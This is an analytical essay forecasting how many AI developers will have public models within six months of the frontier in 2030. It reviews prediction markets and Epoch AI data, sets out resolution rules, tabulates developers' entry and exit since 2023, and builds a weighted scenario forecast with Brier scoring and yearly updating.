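The case for one or two leaders, which includes Dylan Patel's forecast for 2028 and Epoch AI's conservative scenario for 2030, is based on money and chips. Whoever has the most chips and the best models could also gain the most from automated research, which would make their lead harder to close. The case is weakest in assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic will keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips, and their projected share in 2030 depends heavily on how much faster.

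Forecasters who expect a handful of frontier labs can point to current conditions. At the end of 2025, five American companies each had more than half a million H100e, and several of them can buy more chips with income from their other businesses. Leads are short, and a company that falls behind on one release has often caught up with the next. The Metaculus crowd also expects a handful, with about six labs in 2025 and one or two newcomers by 2030. This forecast depends on Meta, SpaceX and Google continuing to pay for models that don't always lead. A rich company can stay in AI without staying at the frontier, as Microsoft did when it dropped off the list of frontier companies after 2023.

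Forecasters who expect many leaders mostly argue that better algorithms and distillation will cut the compute a follower needs, although leaders use better algorithms too. Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, with perhaps twenty developers near the largest training run in 2030, instead assumes heavy investment. Anthropic's disclosure about the modest compute behind most of its 2026 models makes the argument about compute more plausible, because companies that could never afford the largest clusters could train a model close to the frontier with that much.

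These predictions conflict less than they appear to. In 2030, two companies could own or rent 60% of the compute while five or six have models within a few months of the best and fifty have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Forecasters disagree mainly about whether a company with a small share of the compute can stay within a few months of one with a large share. Chinese developers have managed it so far. If leaders begin to withhold their best models, or if automated research starts to favor whoever has the most chips, the forecast that a handful of companies will stay near the frontier is the most likely to fail.

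### Few forecasters, unclear wording and old answers

Small groups answered most of these questions. Only 24 people forecast the 2030 compute gap, so the median could shift a lot if a few of them changed their forecasts. Markets with little money at stake are no better. In September 2025, Metaculus users gave a 4% chance that three frontier labs would jointly commit to limiting their AI's capabilities before 2026. A month later, nine traders on Manifold gave the same outcome a 14% chance. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, but that average covers thousands of markets and doesn't guarantee that a market with nine traders is as accurate.

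Wording has spoiled other questions. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked whether a frontier open-source AI would exist on 1 January of several years. The answer was No for 2024 and Yes for 2025, but Metaculus annulled the 2026 part, so forecasts for that year will never be scored. In the comments on Manifold's *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?*, traders argued over whether a new company could win by lightly modifying a model Meta had released. A leading open-weight model could have dozens of such variants, so whether they count could change the result.

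The best protection against missing data is in a question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting site run by the research organization RAND. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* concerns a model trained with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The developer's own statement settles the question, or Epoch AI's estimate if there is no statement. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates, RAND's team will consult experts. The 2023 questions about frontier labs needed the same fallback.

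The most common problem with forecasts is that they go out of date, and this affects experts as much as hobbyists. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the panel's median forecast was that AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within weeks of the survey closing. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so luck could account for part of the jump.

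The same survey's median forecast was 92 gigawatts for the world's largest data centers at the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Patel expects the industry to add 150 gigawatts between 2026 and 2028 alone. The two figures cover somewhat different facilities, but the difference is too small for both to be right. Forecasters who use the survey's figure will expect far fewer frontier-scale training runs than those who use Patel's.

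Near-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. On the hacking test Cybench, however, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Many had based their forecasts on the test's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend, and some had expected companies to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

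That record covers forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead. The number of frontier developers changes slowly, and an analyst can check it against a list of companies every few months, so the panel's benchmark errors don't give us reason to expect equally large errors in forecasts of the number in 2030. They are a better reason to distrust any 2025 forecast of the gap between open and closed models that hasn't been revised since.

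## Writing a forecast question for 2030 and answering it

Vague definitions spoiled several of the 2023 questions about frontier labs, so a forecast for 2030 should start with a precise question:

> On 31 December 2030, how many separately controlled developers will have a public model at most six months behind the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)?

To apply the six-month test, the analyst finds the highest score any public model had reached before 30 June 2030, then counts the developers whose best model scores at least that high on 31 December. The leader always passes, so the smallest possible answer is one. Epoch AI says it may rescale the index, but that would not change the answer because only the order of the scores matters.

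A fixed score would make a worse bar because revisions to an index can change a model's score. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs above 50 on its Intelligence Index, up from two in early June. By late October, version 5 of the index had reduced the count to two. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80 on the firm's coding index in July, but Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model 55 in September.

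### Resolution rules

1. Take every score from the ECI as Epoch AI publishes it on 1 March 2031, using each model's best publicly available setting. A model without a score by then doesn't count. FutureSearch uses similar wording in a question about Gemini 3.5 Pro, and also allows 60 days for testing. The scores must all come from one day because Epoch AI keeps refitting them. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in one set of Epoch AI's scores from the summer of 2026 and 0.8 points behind it in the September set.
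2. A model is public if anyone can buy access to it or download it. A model that only selected customers can use doesn't count. A model that its developer releases and later withdraws does count, because the question is about who can build such models. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5, then first on the ECI, after a US government directive.
3. Developers under common control count as one. Control means more than half of the voting rights or the power to appoint most of the board. A merger counts only after it closes, and a minority stake, such as Google's in Anthropic, doesn't count.
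4. Rented compute makes no difference. If developers had to own their chips, OpenAI and Anthropic would drop out of the count.
5. The developer must have pretrained the model itself. Fine-tuning another company's open-weight model isn't enough. Distillation is allowed, because outsiders can't reliably tell who has done it.
6. A government laboratory counts as one developer if its model is public. If a government makes several companies build one model together, that project counts once, and each company still counts for any public model of its own. Companies that one government controls count as one, but ordinary regulation isn't control.
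7. If Epoch AI replaces the ECI, use its new headline index. If it stops publishing one, use the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate of general capability, like the ECI. If both are gone, three people named when the question opens apply the six-month test to the best index left.

The second rule has the largest drawback because it excludes unreleased models. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, pointed out that the July rankings that put Kimi K3 third left out Anthropic's unreleased Mythos. In the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, the estimated gap grows from under two months for public models to about six months when Mythos is included. A question about the best systems in existence would be more interesting, but only the developers could resolve it.

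### The answer on 1 September 2026

The rule works on any date. The table shows the results for 1 September 2026, because Epoch AI's September scores are the most recent full set. It uses three windows, and each row includes the developers in the rows above it.

| Window | Bar | Developers added | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| Six months | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | Moonshot, Google, Alibaba | 5 |
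| Twelve months | GPT-5, 150.0 | SpaceXAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai, Thinking Machines | 10 |

The six-month count of five is sensitive to small differences in score. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 missed the bar by 0.07 points, and its 90% interval is almost four points wide. If the rule treated scores within 1.1 points as tied, SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Meta would qualify and the count would be eight. The count depends just as much on the date. On 6 September GPT-5.4 Pro became more than six months old, which raised the bar to 158.6. Without new releases, Moonshot, Google and Alibaba would have dropped out that day, leaving two developers.

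The answer also depends on the index. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that SpaceX and Meta had rejoined the leading group, partly because Grok 4.6 was almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On the ECI, Grok 4.6 was 4.9 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. On an index made only of private tests, where open-weight models lag further behind, Moonshot would probably fall outside the leading group.

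### Who has entered and left since 2023

Applying the six-month rule to the last day of each month from December 2023 to August 2026 gives 33 counts. Eleven developers were in the group at least once.

| Developer | Month-ends in the group, out of 33 | First entered | On 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33 | March 2023 | In |
| Anthropic | 30 | February 2024 | In |
| Google | 25 | May 2024 | In |
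| Alibaba | 12 | September 2024 | In |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 11 | December 2024 | Out |
| DeepSeek | 7 | December 2024 | Out |
| Meta | 6 | July 2024 | Out |
| Moonshot | 4 | January 2026 | In |
| Microsoft | 3 | December 2024 | Out |
| Mistral | 3 | July 2024 | Out |
| Z.ai | 1 | April 2026 | Out |

The average count is 4.1, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for 2.7 and the other eight developers for 1.4. A forecast for 2030 therefore depends mostly on whether those three keep up and how many others happen to be close on the day the question resolves.

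xAI had the fastest rise of any new company, reaching the group 17 months after its launch in 2023. Since then it has entered four times and dropped out four times, and it was in the group for just over half of the period. Moonshot, also founded in 2023, took until January 2026, and its first stay lasted less than two weeks. No company founded after 2023 has entered. The nearest is Thinking Machines, founded in 2025, which only just passed the twelve-month bar in September 2026.

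Some developers that left the group have not returned. Inflection trained a model with about 10^25 FLOP in 2023, but Microsoft hired its co-founders and most of its staff in March 2024, and the ECI has no score for it. Mistral was in the group for 11 weeks in 2024. By September 2026 its best model was more than 20 months behind.

Meta entered the group in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B and fell out ten days before the end of that year. Llama 4 didn't bring it back in 2025, but Muse Spark did in April 2026, for six weeks. Google has also dropped out and returned, most recently between June and August 2026.

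Artificial Analysis (2026) concluded that there was no consolidation during 2025, and the monthly counts support its view. They average 3.8 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and 4.1 in the first eight months of 2026. The year-end counts are one in 2023, six in 2024 and three in 2025. The drop in 2025 looks like consolidation, but the year-end counts mostly reflect which models were new in December.

On 16 October 2025 the group had six members. The next day it had one, because o3 had become more than six months old and only OpenAI had a better model. Anthropic missed the new bar by 0.13 points. Google and Anthropic had rejoined by 24 November. A forecast for a single day has to allow for swings like this, so a second question about the average of the twelve month-end counts in 2030 would measure concentration better.

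| Developers in the group | Month-ends, out of 33 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 7 | 21% |
| 3 or 4 | 11 | 33% |
| 5 or 6 | 12 | 36% |
| 7 | 3 | 9% |

These frequencies are a rough base rate. Neighboring months are not independent, so 33 counts give much less information than 33 independent trials would. The counts for early 2024 may also be too low, because the ECI table has no score for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model then.

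### Four scenarios and a distribution

The base rate assumes that 2030 will look like the past three years. To allow for other possibilities, the analyst can define a few scenarios, estimate the chance of each count in each scenario, and take a weighted average across the scenarios. The weights and chances below are illustrative judgments.

| Scenario | Weight | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | 7 or more |
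|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies pull ahead | 30% | 50% | 35% | 10% | 5% |
| Much like 2024 to 2026 | 40% | 20% | 35% | 35% | 10% |
| Many developers keep up | 20% | 5% | 20% | 35% | 40% |
| Leaders hold back their best models | 10% | 10% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| Combined forecast | 100% | 25% | 32% | 27% | 16% |

The chance of one or two developers, for example, is 0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 25%.

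In the first scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic take most of the world's AI compute, or automated research lets the leaders speed up. Epoch AI's conservative scenario, with three models near the largest run in 2030, fits here. The argument in Interconnects that only real revenue attracts more investment also fits, since Chinese developers earn far less than the American leaders. The estimated chance of three or more is still 50% in this scenario, because Chinese developers have stayed about six months behind while using a small fraction of the leaders' compute.

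The second scenario uses the rounded base rate. It gets the most weight because the monthly average has moved little since 2024. It also fits Interconnects' observation that closed models have four substantive providers while the open-weight field is far more crowded.

In the third scenario, better algorithms and distillation keep the cost of following the leading labs low, or heavy investment pays for dozens of large training runs, such as the 56 in Epoch AI's aggressive scenario. The Metaculus forecasts of six labs at the end of 2025 and about two newcomers by 2030 fall between the second and third scenarios.

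In the fourth scenario, the count can rise even though the best systems have become more concentrated. If the leaders sell only weaker versions of their models, the public bar drops and followers pass it more easily. But followers would also lose access to the strongest models for distillation, which would tend to lower the count, so the probabilities in that row are spread widely.

Changing the weights changes the answer moderately.

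| Change to the weights | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 32% | 27% | 16% |
| Move 20 points from "much like 2024 to 2026" to "two companies pull ahead" | 31% | 32% | 22% | 15% |
| Move 20 points from "two companies pull ahead" to "many developers keep up" | 16% | 29% | 32% | 23% |

The chance of three or four stays close to 30% throughout, while the chance of one or two nearly doubles between the last row and the middle one. Someone sure two companies will pull ahead would put the chance of one or two at 50%, so the argument about compute matters more than any other input.

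### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score also works for questions with several possible answers. The analyst adds up the squared differences for all the answers, so the score runs from 0, for complete confidence in the right answer, to 2, for complete confidence in a wrong one.

If four developers qualify on 31 December 2030, the combined forecast scores

0.25² + (0.32 − 1)² + 0.27² + 0.16² = 0.62

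For comparison, the table also includes scores for the rounded base rate and for a forecaster who gives every range 25%.

| Outcome | Combined forecast | Base rate | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 7 or more | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.75 |

The scenarios score better than the base rate only if the count is below three or above six. If the forecast's own probabilities are right, its expected score is 0.74, barely better than giving every outcome an equal chance. The forecast reflects how little anyone can know four years ahead, but one question can't show much forecasting skill.

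Two changes would make the scoring more informative. The Brier score gives a forecast of seven or more the same penalty whether the true count is six or one. Asking three yes-or-no questions (at least three, at least five, at least seven) and adding up their scores gives credit for being close. Asking the same question for the end of every year from 2026 to 2030 would give five results instead of one.

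### Revising it each year

The most direct evidence is the average of the twelve month-end counts. Suppose it falls below 2.5 in 2027, lower than in any year so far. Before seeing the result, the analyst writes down how likely that would be in each scenario, for example 40%, 10%, 5% and 10% in the order of the table. Multiplying these by the scenarios' current weights gives 0.12, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.18. Dividing each by this total gives new weights of 67%, 22%, 6% and 6%. The chance of one or two developers in 2030 rises from 25% to 39%.

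Four other observations deserve the same treatment every year:

- OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's AI compute, about 18% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI updates the underlying datasets on chips, revenue and spending. A share near 40% by the end of 2028 would favor the first scenario.
- The average lag of the best Chinese model on the ECI. At 6.0 months in 2026, it is right at the cutoff. A lag that settled at nine months would remove most Chinese developers from the count, and a lag of three would bring in several at once.
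- First-time entrants. Eight developers entered for the first time in 2024, none in 2025 and two in the first eight months of 2026. A company founded after 2023 would be the first of its kind.
- The time between a leader finishing a model and selling it, and any government order that restricts access. Longer delays favor the fourth scenario.

The first check is weeks away, on 31 December 2026, and the bar will probably be Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, which scored 162.5 in September. Its score may have changed, since Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page now lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156, up from 154.6, and gives 173 as the best score on the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro has already matched Claude Fable 5.1, a later model than Fable 5, on the Progress Index, and Google has released the Gemini 4 series since the September scores. If the ECI results are similar, at least four developers will qualify.
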